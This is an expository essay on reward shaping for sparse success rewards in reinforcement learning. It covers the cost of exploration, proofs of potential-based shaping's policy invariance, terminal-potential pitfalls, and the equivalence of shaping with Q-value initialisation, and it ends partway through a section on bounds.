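# Reward shaping for sparse success signals in reinforcement learning, and why it scales poorly to image-based tasks

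## Why a success-or-failure reward can teach an agent nothing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to make larger rewards more likely, without ever being shown the right action. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Atari games and Go and to fly helicopters, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics and repairing software.

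The easiest reward to write is one the agent receives only when it finishes the task. But an agent that never finishes the task by luck never receives anything to learn from. In reward shaping, a long-standing remedy, the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, such as for moving closer to the goal. Shaping is easiest to apply where a computer can read exact positions and distances, and much harder where the agent sees only camera images.

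### The basic terms, on one task

In this section's example, a robot arm must pick up a block from a table and put it on a target spot. The *agent* is the program that controls the arm. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, which here means the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position, orientation and speed of the block. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing its fingers. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, usually with some randomness during training. Learning means changing the policy. An *attempt*, also called an "episode" or "rollout", is one run from a starting position to success or a time limit.

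The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.98, a reward 50 steps away is multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so a policy that places the block sooner gets a higher return. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average from state s. It is high when the gripper holds the block just above the spot and low when the block has rolled to the far edge of the table. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

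An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values, starting from a table of guesses. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the largest estimated Q-value in the next state. The effect of a reward on the estimates therefore spreads backwards, one state at a time, from the place where the agent found it.

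### The sparse binary reward

A *sparse binary reward* is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step. For the arm, the designer only needs to test whether the block is within a set distance of the spot. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used such a test to train a simulated arm on almost exactly this task. Their reward was −1 per step until success and 0 afterwards, a difference that will matter below.

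A success-or-failure reward appeals to designers because it specifies only the outcome they want, so nobody has to decide in advance how a robot arm should approach a block or which way to carry it. Andrychowicz and colleagues add that a carefully engineered reward requires expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task's domain, and that nobody can write one when the right behaviour is unknown.

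In their own experiment, they could not at first train any policy to pick up the box and place it in the air. They solved this by recording a single state in which the gripper already held the box and starting half of the training attempts from there. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, traces the same worry to the training of animals and children. A trainer who rewards only the complete, complicated performance may never give a reward, because random behaviour may never produce that performance.

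### A batch of failures gives no gradient

Many current systems learn by a policy gradient. The agent makes a batch of N attempts, and the method then adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and the inner sum points towards making the actions of that attempt more likely. The reward multiplies everything. If all N attempts fail, every Rᵢ is 0 and so is the whole expression. An attempt in which the arm lifted the block and dropped it a centimetre from the spot counts for exactly as much as one in which the arm waved about in the air.

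The usual refinements do not help when every attempt fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Every Rollout Fails* that if the rewards are identical, every attempt gets an advantage of zero and the part of the gradient that depends on reward vanishes. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, but then the policy can already do the task. Other terms in the training objective, such as a bonus for randomness, may still change the parameters, but they carry no information about how to do the task.

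How often this happens depends on p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. The chance that K independent attempts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this formula to work out when hints help a language model. With p = 0.001 and groups of eight attempts, 99.2% of groups contain no success. It takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

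Large models have this problem too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs. The engineers had fixed the instabilities that wrecked earlier runs, and the run looked healthy by the usual signs. Yet at step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Hou and colleagues tracked a fixed set of software tasks that their model initially failed. With plain GRPO, the model came to solve 8.1% of them. They then had a stronger model take over briefly in the middle of failed attempts before handing control back, and trained on the stretches that led to success. This raised the share to 18.9%. Much of the model's apparent inability came from having no successes to reinforce.

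### How much one attempt can convey

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a success-or-failure signal can carry. The average information in one outcome, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A success-or-failure reward conveys the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the probability of success p is 0.5. At p = 0.001, the average is about 0.011 bits. A failure then conveys only about 0.0014 bits because it is expected. A success would convey nearly 10 bits, but it occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts.

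Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies this ceiling to language models. Ordinary training on text provides about 3 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an attempt at a reasoning problem may take more than 10,000 tokens to yield at most one bit. The essay notes that the ceiling is not an estimate of what a model learns, that some bits are more useful than others, and that scoring partial success raises the ceiling.

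Reinforcement learning works on language models even though a success-or-failure reward carries few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes models that go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. It speculates that this happens because every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text don't. That seems right, but it doesn't address the case where p is near zero. The essay accepts that the model must already succeed at some non-trivial rate, and credits earlier training on text with getting it there. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the same dependence on initial success for video models solving puzzles. A robot arm whose policy starts from random parameters has no earlier training to raise its initial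 success rate.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

To see how fast p can fall, suppose a task consists of 20 choices, each between two actions. The right action moves the agent one place forward along a chain, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is 1 at the end of the chain and 0 everywhere else.

Let Eₖ be the average number of steps that random play needs to make k correct choices in a row. To get there the agent must first make k − 1 in a row and then choose once more. Half the time it is done, and half the time it starts again from nothing:

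Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₖ, which gives Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 2.

With E₀ = 0, the solution is Eₖ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2. Reaching the goal once takes an average of 62 steps with five choices, 2,046 with ten, and 2,097,150 with twenty. A robot that acts ten times a second would need about two and a half days to succeed once with twenty choices, and nearly seven years with thirty.

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) analyses a nearly identical chain under the name "reset state space". Its start state has only one action, so each return to the start adds a step. The average number of steps to the goal for n states is 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2, which also grows exponentially with n.

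If its table starts at zero, Q-learning does no better than random play until its first success. Each update replaces a guess with the reward received, which is 0, plus γ times the best guess for the next state, which is also 0. Every entry therefore stays at 0, and the table keeps no record of what the agent has tried. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the worst case falls to the order of n³ steps for n states if every Q-value starts at 1 instead of 0, or if the values start at 0 and every step gives a reward of −1. This corrected earlier researchers' conclusion that such learners either take exponential time or need extra mechanisms.

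The chain shows why so small a change has such a large effect. Suppose every guess starts at 1 and γ is 0.9. The first time the agent takes the wrong action in some state, the guess for that action falls to 0.9 or lower, because no reward came and no later guess exceeds 1. The guess for the untried action is still 1, so the agent takes that action on its next visit. Giving a reward of −1 per step and starting the guesses at zero works the same way, since zero is too high when every true value is negative. With 21 states, n³ is 9,261. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so this figure doesn't predict the number of steps, but it is orders of magnitude below two million. Koenig and Simmons also showed, in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), that no method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on the order n³ in the worst case. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value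 Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains more generally that the agent must find the goal at least once before it can learn the best policy, and that guesses that start below the true values can make that search exponentially long.

Whether the agent fails therefore depends as much on its starting guesses as on the reward. Adjusting those guesses is not a general solution, because it has two limitations.

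The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where an action in a given state always has the same result. When results are random, a run of bad luck can make the agent underestimate a good action, and an agent that always takes the best-looking action may then never try it again. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Lim and DeJong tested a chain in which the right action succeeded only 80% of the time and a second, easier goal in the other direction gave a reward of 1 instead of 10. Learners with low initial value estimates soon settled on the poorer goal and stayed there, doing worse than purely random exploration. High initial estimates still helped enormously in these tests.

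The more serious limit is that n, the number of states, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a toy problem with a row of switches, where each action flips one switch and the agent must match a target pattern. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the patterns match, a scheme that Koenig and Simmons had shown to be tractable. But 40 switches have 2⁴⁰ settings, over a trillion, so a bound polynomial in n is still too large to be useful. A standard deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, solved the problem only up to 13 switches. In the view of Andrychowicz and colleagues, better exploration methods would not help, because the space is too large to search without some indication of where the target lies.

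### Finding the goal, and knowing what led to it

The problem so far has been *exploration*, where the agent never reaches the goal and so never receives a reward. Sparse rewards also cause a separate problem, *credit assignment*, once the agent succeeds. Suppose the arm places the block after 200 actions and receives its reward of 1. The firm grip at step 90 mattered and the detour at step 30 did not, but the simple policy gradient above makes all 200 actions more likely by the same rule. *What Broke & Why* reports that successes were scarce and that one final reward could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

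*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) separates the difficulty of finding a first success from the difficulty of assigning credit for it. It tested four training methods on a graph puzzle that the language model never solved by chance. Two of the methods assign credit step by step, and they ran for about five times as long as the others to allow for their slower updates. All four ended with a success rate of zero. On a smaller version of the puzzle, which the model sometimes solved from the outset, all four methods learned it, and VinePPO, one of the step-by-step methods, needed fewer updates than a variant of GRPO. In these experiments, better credit assignment sped up learning only when the model already had some successes to learn from.

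Those two methods score each intermediate step by running the same model onward from it and counting how often it succeeds, so if the model never succeeds, every step scores zero. A hand-written intermediate reward does not depend on the agent's own successes. The arm can earn a reward for closing its fingers on the block even if it has never placed one, because the designer knows that placing a block starts with gripping it.

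## How a shaping reward is added, and when it leaves the task unchanged

Animal trainers used shaping long before programmers did. To teach a dog to fetch slippers, a trainer rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Parr, who gives this example, notes that a person can keep adjusting the rewards while playing with a pet, but doubts that this is practical or desirable with a robot.

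Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) describes a group of mobile robots that received intermediate rewards while learning to forage. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a robot that learned several tasks by "successive approximations", a technique trainers use to change behaviour gradually with well-timed rewards.

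In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding a second reward F to the task reward R:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′),

where s is the state before the action a and s′ the state after it. For the robot arm, R is 1 when the block reaches the target spot, and F might pay a little whenever the gripper gets closer to the block. The agent trains on R′, but the designer still judges it by R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses. The danger is that the best policy for R′ may be a poor policy for R.

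### Bonuses worth more than the task

In the best-known case, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest. The learning method had worked correctly, because R′ rewarded circling.

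Parr describes a soccer robot that failed in a similar way. Its designers wanted it to score goals, and added a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves along a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step forward. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so moving one step forward and then back gives a net reward of 1. Going straight to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, but without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever accumulates unlimited reward.

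Discounting limits the value of endless shuttling, but not always enough to make reaching the goal worth more. At γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106. Raising the discount factor after testing the bonus can therefore make shuttling the better choice.

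Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, did the same calculation for a small grid world where the agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap. Their faulty bonus rewarded every move toward the goal and gave no penalty for moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever yields a total of about 2.0, while reaching the goal yields less than 1. They trained 20 agents with a bonus of this kind, and none of them learned the task.

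The remedy in Klassen's example is to subtract the forward bonus whenever the agent steps back. A backward step then gives a reward of −1 − 3 = −4, and stepping forward and back gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is just the penalty for taking two steps. One way to do this is to assign the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and, at each move, add the new position's number minus the old one's to the reward. The agent can no longer gain from a loop, because it ends on the number it started from.

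### The theorem and its first proof

The numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 are an example of a *potential*, written Φ, which assigns to each state a number for how promising the designer thinks it is. With discounting, the shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ. This property is called *policy invariance*, and the method is called *potential-based shaping*.

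Klassen's proof starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the Q-values of the best policy. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action afterwards, averaged over the states that may follow:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, this time inside the maximum:

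Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward R′. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R′(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the table of optimal Q-values for the shaped task. Shaping has lowered every Q-value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the action that was best before is still best.

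Likewise, the value of any policy in the shaped task is its original value minus Φ(s). A policy that falls two points short of the best one in the shaped task therefore also falls two points short in the original. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

### The second proof: adding up one attempt

The other proof follows the agent through a single attempt and adds up its shaping rewards. With discounting, the sum over T steps is

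[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) for arriving in s₁ and pays γΦ(s₁) for leaving it, and the same happens at every state in between. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so it does not change how policies rank.

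Potential-based shaping can give a positive reward for a loop, but the agent cannot raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle earns nothing. Suppose the potential for the robot arm is minus the distance in centimetres from gripper to block, and γ is 0.98. Moving from 10 centimetres to 8 earns 0.98 × (−8) + 10 = 2.16. Moving back earns −1.8, or −1.764 after discounting, so the round trip earns 0.396. An arm that stays at 10 centimetres earns 0.2 per step, which also comes to 0.396 over two steps after discounting, so the shaping does not repeat the bicycle's mistake.

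The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) makes the terms cancel. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. The shaping reward is then larger by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, so if the potentials are positive, the agent gets extra reward for staying where the potential is high.

Adding up the shaping rewards over each attempt has an advantage over the Bellman proof when the agent cannot see the whole state, because the sum is the same for every path, however the agent chose its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee, apart from a small correction for time limits, to agents that see only a few squares around them while the training program computes Φ from the full map. The guarantee could also apply to a camera-based robot, provided something can compute Φ at each step, which is harder from the camera image alone.

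### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any transformation of the reward may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", that is, about how actions change the state and what the task rewards. This means that each shaping reward that does not come from a potential does damage in some environment, but it may be harmless in the environment at hand. In Klassen's row of positions, for example, the plain bonus of 3 would be harmless if the agent could not move backwards, because every attempt would then collect it exactly three times.

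*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much more freedom the designer has when the environment's dynamics are fixed and known. The designer may choose any function Ψ of the state as the new value function. The new reward R′ keeps the same optimal actions if R′ + γΨ(s′) averages Ψ(s) for every optimal action and less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Many rewards that meet this condition could not be produced by a potential. However, to write one directly, the designer must already know which actions are optimal, and would then have little need for reinforcement learning.

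Another way around the converse is to correct the shaping reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus, so that all optimal actions stay equally good and the others stay worse. According to Bahrpeyma, this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier potential-based corrections had lost it. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

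### The potential must be zero where an attempt ends

Most training uses episodes that end, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. It becomes an extra reward that depends on where the agent stopped, and therefore on its actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the problem with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ after shaping and the bad one 1,000γ. The agent prefers the bad ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

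Grześ's solution is to set Φ to zero in the state where an attempt ends. An earlier idea, setting the final shaping *reward* to zero, fails because the sum then ends at the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's choices.

This condition is easy to overlook. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, described the 1999 theorem as covering tasks of finite length but did not mention this condition. Klassen's slides require a goal potential of zero in the undiscounted case, yet the worked example gives the goal a potential of 9. This is harmless here because there is only one goal and no discounting, so every completed attempt receives the same extra 9. With the goal potential at zero, the last step would earn 100 − 9 = 91, and the agent would lose the 9 points it had collected on the way.

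The rule has an awkward side effect when potentials are negative, for example when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. Ending an attempt raises the potential to zero, and the agent receives the increase as a reward even if the attempt failed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled their straight-line potential to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway along, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole attempt either way, so dying in the lava is never optimal. But agents have not learned this early in training, and in that phase their agents died in the lava more than twice as often with this potential.

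### Time limits count as endings

Training programs usually cut an attempt off after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state then depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is a different problem from maximising the original return. Grześ therefore treats a state where time runs out like any other final state, which needs a potential of zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the rule to attempts of varying length by setting the potential to zero at the step where each attempt ends.

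How much the leftover term matters depends on γ and the time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged at the time limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term was at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 0.98 and a limit of 50 steps, that maximum would be 36%, and an agent could gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out instead of finishing the task.

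Obeying the rule also has a drawback. If every attempt ends at zero potential, the shaping rewards of each attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). If the task itself also gives no reward before success, all failed attempts from the same starting state have the same shaped return, however close they came to succeeding. GRPO, which compares the total rewards of a group of attempts, would again give each attempt an advantage of zero if they all failed. Correct potential-based shaping can therefore help only a method that uses the rewards of individual steps, not just their total.

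*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks this rule by keeping non-zero potentials at the end of an attempt, so that an attempt ending near the goal scores higher than one ending far from it. It gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in order to speed up learning. This may be reasonable when the agent would otherwise learn nothing, but the designer then has to check that the agent finishes the task.

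### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed. Many methods compute the potential automatically and revise it as the agent learns, and some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can. They attach a time to each potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. Suppose the arm reaches a state with potential 3, and the program raises that state's potential to 5 before the arm moves on. Leaving the state must still cost 3, the figure used when the arm arrived. The two payments then cancel as before, and the whole sum again depends only on the starting state. To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never stabilised.

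Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to a particular choice of starting Q-values. This equivalence is lost when the potential changes during learning, because the starting values cannot reflect later changes.

Many current systems store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them again later, which complicates shaping when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of computing the shaping reward for these stored steps. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recomputes both from the current potential, each step has the right form, but every revision gives the agent a new shaped task to learn. All of these tasks have the same optimal policies, but the theorem does not show whether an agent learns well while its rewards keep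 changing.

Calling a shaping reward potential-based does not guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts the case of a method for turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential, which other researchers later showed could alter the optimal policy. They proposed instead to shrink the shaping signal until it disappears by the end of training.

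### A guarantee about the destination only

Policy invariance means that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best, whether the potential is helpful or useless. If the numbers in Klassen's row are reversed, so that the four positions have potentials 9, 6, 3 and 0 and the goal has 0, each of the first three steps towards the goal gives a reward of −4 and each step away gives +2. Going straight to the goal is still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees. But an agent that has never reached the goal receives only rewards that favour moving away from it. Parr notes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but finds it reassuring that the optimal policy stays the same. That is limited reassurance for a designer with a fixed training budget, since an agent may use up the budget before it finds that policy.

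## How shaping speeds up learning, and how much of the answer it contains

A good potential can shorten an impractically long search. In the earlier chain of 20 choices, one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, and random play needs about two million steps to reach the end. Let the potential Φ be the number of correct choices so far, from 0 at the start to 19 just before the last choice.

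With γ = 0.98, the right action at place k earns a shaping reward of 0.98(k + 1) − k, or 0.98 − 0.02k, which is positive all along the chain. The wrong action takes the potential from k to 0 and earns −k. Consider a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the larger Q-value and picks at random when the two are equal. On its first visit to place k both entries are zero, so it guesses. After a right guess the entry rises above zero, and the learner repeats that action on every later visit. After a wrong guess the entry falls below zero, and next time the learner takes the other action. (The estimated value of the start also enters this update and has risen by then, but always by less than k.)

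A wrong guess at place k costs one step, plus k steps to get back. It happens half the time, so its average cost is ½(k + 1). At the start itself a wrong choice earns 0 and leaves the tie unbroken, which adds one step on average. The average number of steps to the end of the chain is therefore

20 + 1 + ½(2 + 3 + … + 20) = 125.5.

A learner that guesses wrong once at every place in the 20-choice chain needs 230 actions. For n choices, the average is (n² + 5n + 2)/4 actions, which grows with the square of the chain's length instead of doubling with each added choice. At ten actions a second, a robot would reach the end of the 20-choice chain in about 13 seconds on average with shaping, compared with two and a half days without it. For a 30-choice chain, it would take 26 seconds with shaping and nearly seven years without it.

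The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of shaping, because high starting guesses alone make the search polynomial in chains like this one. The potential also contains the whole solution, because anyone who has its values can find the right action at each place by trying both and keeping the one that raises Φ.

### Distance and flags on a grid

Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved the invariance theorem, also tested potentials that a designer could write from a rough idea of the task. Klassen describes the experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Away from the walls the random moves cancel out on average, so an agent heading for the goal gains about 0.8 squares per step. The number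 of steps still needed is then roughly the Manhattan distance (the number of squares across plus the number down) divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that:

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal)/0.8.

On a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. A move aimed at the goal raises the potential by 1 on average, which cancels the −1 reward for the step. A move aimed away from the goal gives a total reward of −2 on average. Without shaping, both moves give −1, and the learner can tell them apart only after value estimates have spread back from the goal.

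The experiments also used 0.5Φ₀, which puts the goal at half its estimated distance. Moves towards the goal then average −0.5 and moves away average −1.5. The gap is half as large, but moves towards the goal still score higher, so a designer can be wrong about the distance by a factor of two and still guide the learner in the right direction.

In the second experiment the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

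Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t estimates the steps needed to reach the goal directly. It starts at −0.9t and rises by t/5 with each flag. Between flags it is constant, so the agent gets no help in finding the next one, and the designer doesn't need to know where the flags are. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one and with no shaping. Klassen concludes from the experiments that thinking in potentials helps in finding useful shaping rewards. The flag potential contains much less of the answer than the distance potential, since it supplies milestones and leaves the routes between them to the learner.

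### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Wiewiora's proof that a fixed potential is equivalent to a choice of starting Q-values takes only a few lines. Compare two Q-learners that go through the same sequence of steps. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second starts from Q₀ + Φ, so that every action in state s begins Φ(s) higher, and receives only the task reward. Write Δ(s, a) for the total change that learning has made to an entry so far. At the outset Δ is zero everywhere in both tables. Suppose that it is still the same in both when the agent moves from s to s′. The first learner then changes its entry in proportion to

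r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

and the second in proportion to

r + γ maxₐ′[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two expressions are equal. Both entries change by the same amount, so Δ stays the same in both tables after every step.

The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values therefore behaves identically in both learners. The greedy rule and its usual randomised versions all choose this way. In the chain, the entries for both actions at place 5 would start at 5. The right action leads to a place with a guess of 6, so its entry moves towards 0.98 × 6 = 5.88. The difference between 5.88 and 5 is 0.88, which is the shaping reward for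 that step.

On this account, shaping gives the learner initial value estimates, which experience then corrects. For tasks with a table of states, Wiewiora advises initializing the table with Φ and leaving the rewards unchanged. The result also implies that if a potential sets the starting values too low, the exponentially long search can return.

The equivalence is much weaker for neural networks. Wiewiora's proof requires a separate table entry for each state and action, but in a network, an update for one state also changes the outputs for others. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence holds for nonlinear networks, for arbitrary learning rules, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. It is also hard to make an untrained network output a chosen function, so shaping rewards are the more practical way to supply the same information, though they have not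 been proven to have the same effect.

### The ideal potential is the optimal value function

If shaping supplies starting guesses, the best potential should be the right answer, V\*, the value function of the best policy. Klassen points out that Φ = V\* makes every optimal value in the shaped task zero, which would make learning easy. The average shaped reward for an action becomes

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

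which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other. In the chain, V\* is 0.98⁹, or about 0.83, at place 10 and about 0.68 at the start. At place 10 the right action earns exactly 0 and the wrong one about −0.17. The learner can judge an action from its immediate reward and never has to wait for the end of the attempt.

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value the "reward horizon". Laud argues that the purpose of shaping is to shorten this horizon, and that rewarding each action by how much it improves the state reduces the horizon to a single step. Experiments on a grid and with a simulated two-legged walker supported the prediction that a shorter reward horizon speeds up learning.

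Writing down V\* requires knowing how well the best policy would do from every state, which usually nobody knows before solving the task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains a model to write computer-checked proofs, defines an ideal potential from the value function. Because the true values aren't available, it uses this potential only as a guide to what good step-by-step rewards should look like.

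A potential can still help a lot when its values are wrong, as long as it puts neighbouring states in the right order. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) give a small example in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* with a row of ten positions. The best policy is always to go right, through a penalty of 0.2, even though a reward of 0.1 lies close by on the left. They tried the value functions of two poor policies as guidance, one short-sighted and the other completely random. The random policy earned less from the starting position, but its values were the better guide because they followed the same trend along the row as the optimal values, V\*.

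A potential helps the learner by ranking states in the right order, and that ranking is also part of the solution. Wherever the potential ranks the next states correctly, the learner no longer has to search. A potential that does this everywhere amounts to a policy, since an agent could try each action and keep the one with the best immediate result. So the more a potential helps, the closer it is to a solution. A later section discusses whether this means that shaping merely hides knowledge the designer had to supply.

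Ordinary potential-based shaping does not get the full benefit of knowing V\*. Cheng and colleagues note that the discount factor is unchanged, so the algorithm still looks far ahead and keeps exploring to work out long-term consequences already included in V\*. Their method lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and adds (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward, where h is the designer's guess at V\*. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step, and at λ = 1 it faces the original task. Raising λ during training shifts the agent from relying on the guess to relying on its own experience. In the ten-position example, the good guess led to the best policy at λ = 0.5 or below, while the bad guess still gave a wrong policy at 0.5. The method speeds up learning but gives up the invariance guarantee until λ reaches 1.

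### Bounds on the gain

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) aims to prove that shaping can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. It assumes that the designer supplies an approximate value function Ṽ that underestimates the optimal value V\* by at most a factor of β, so that V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state.

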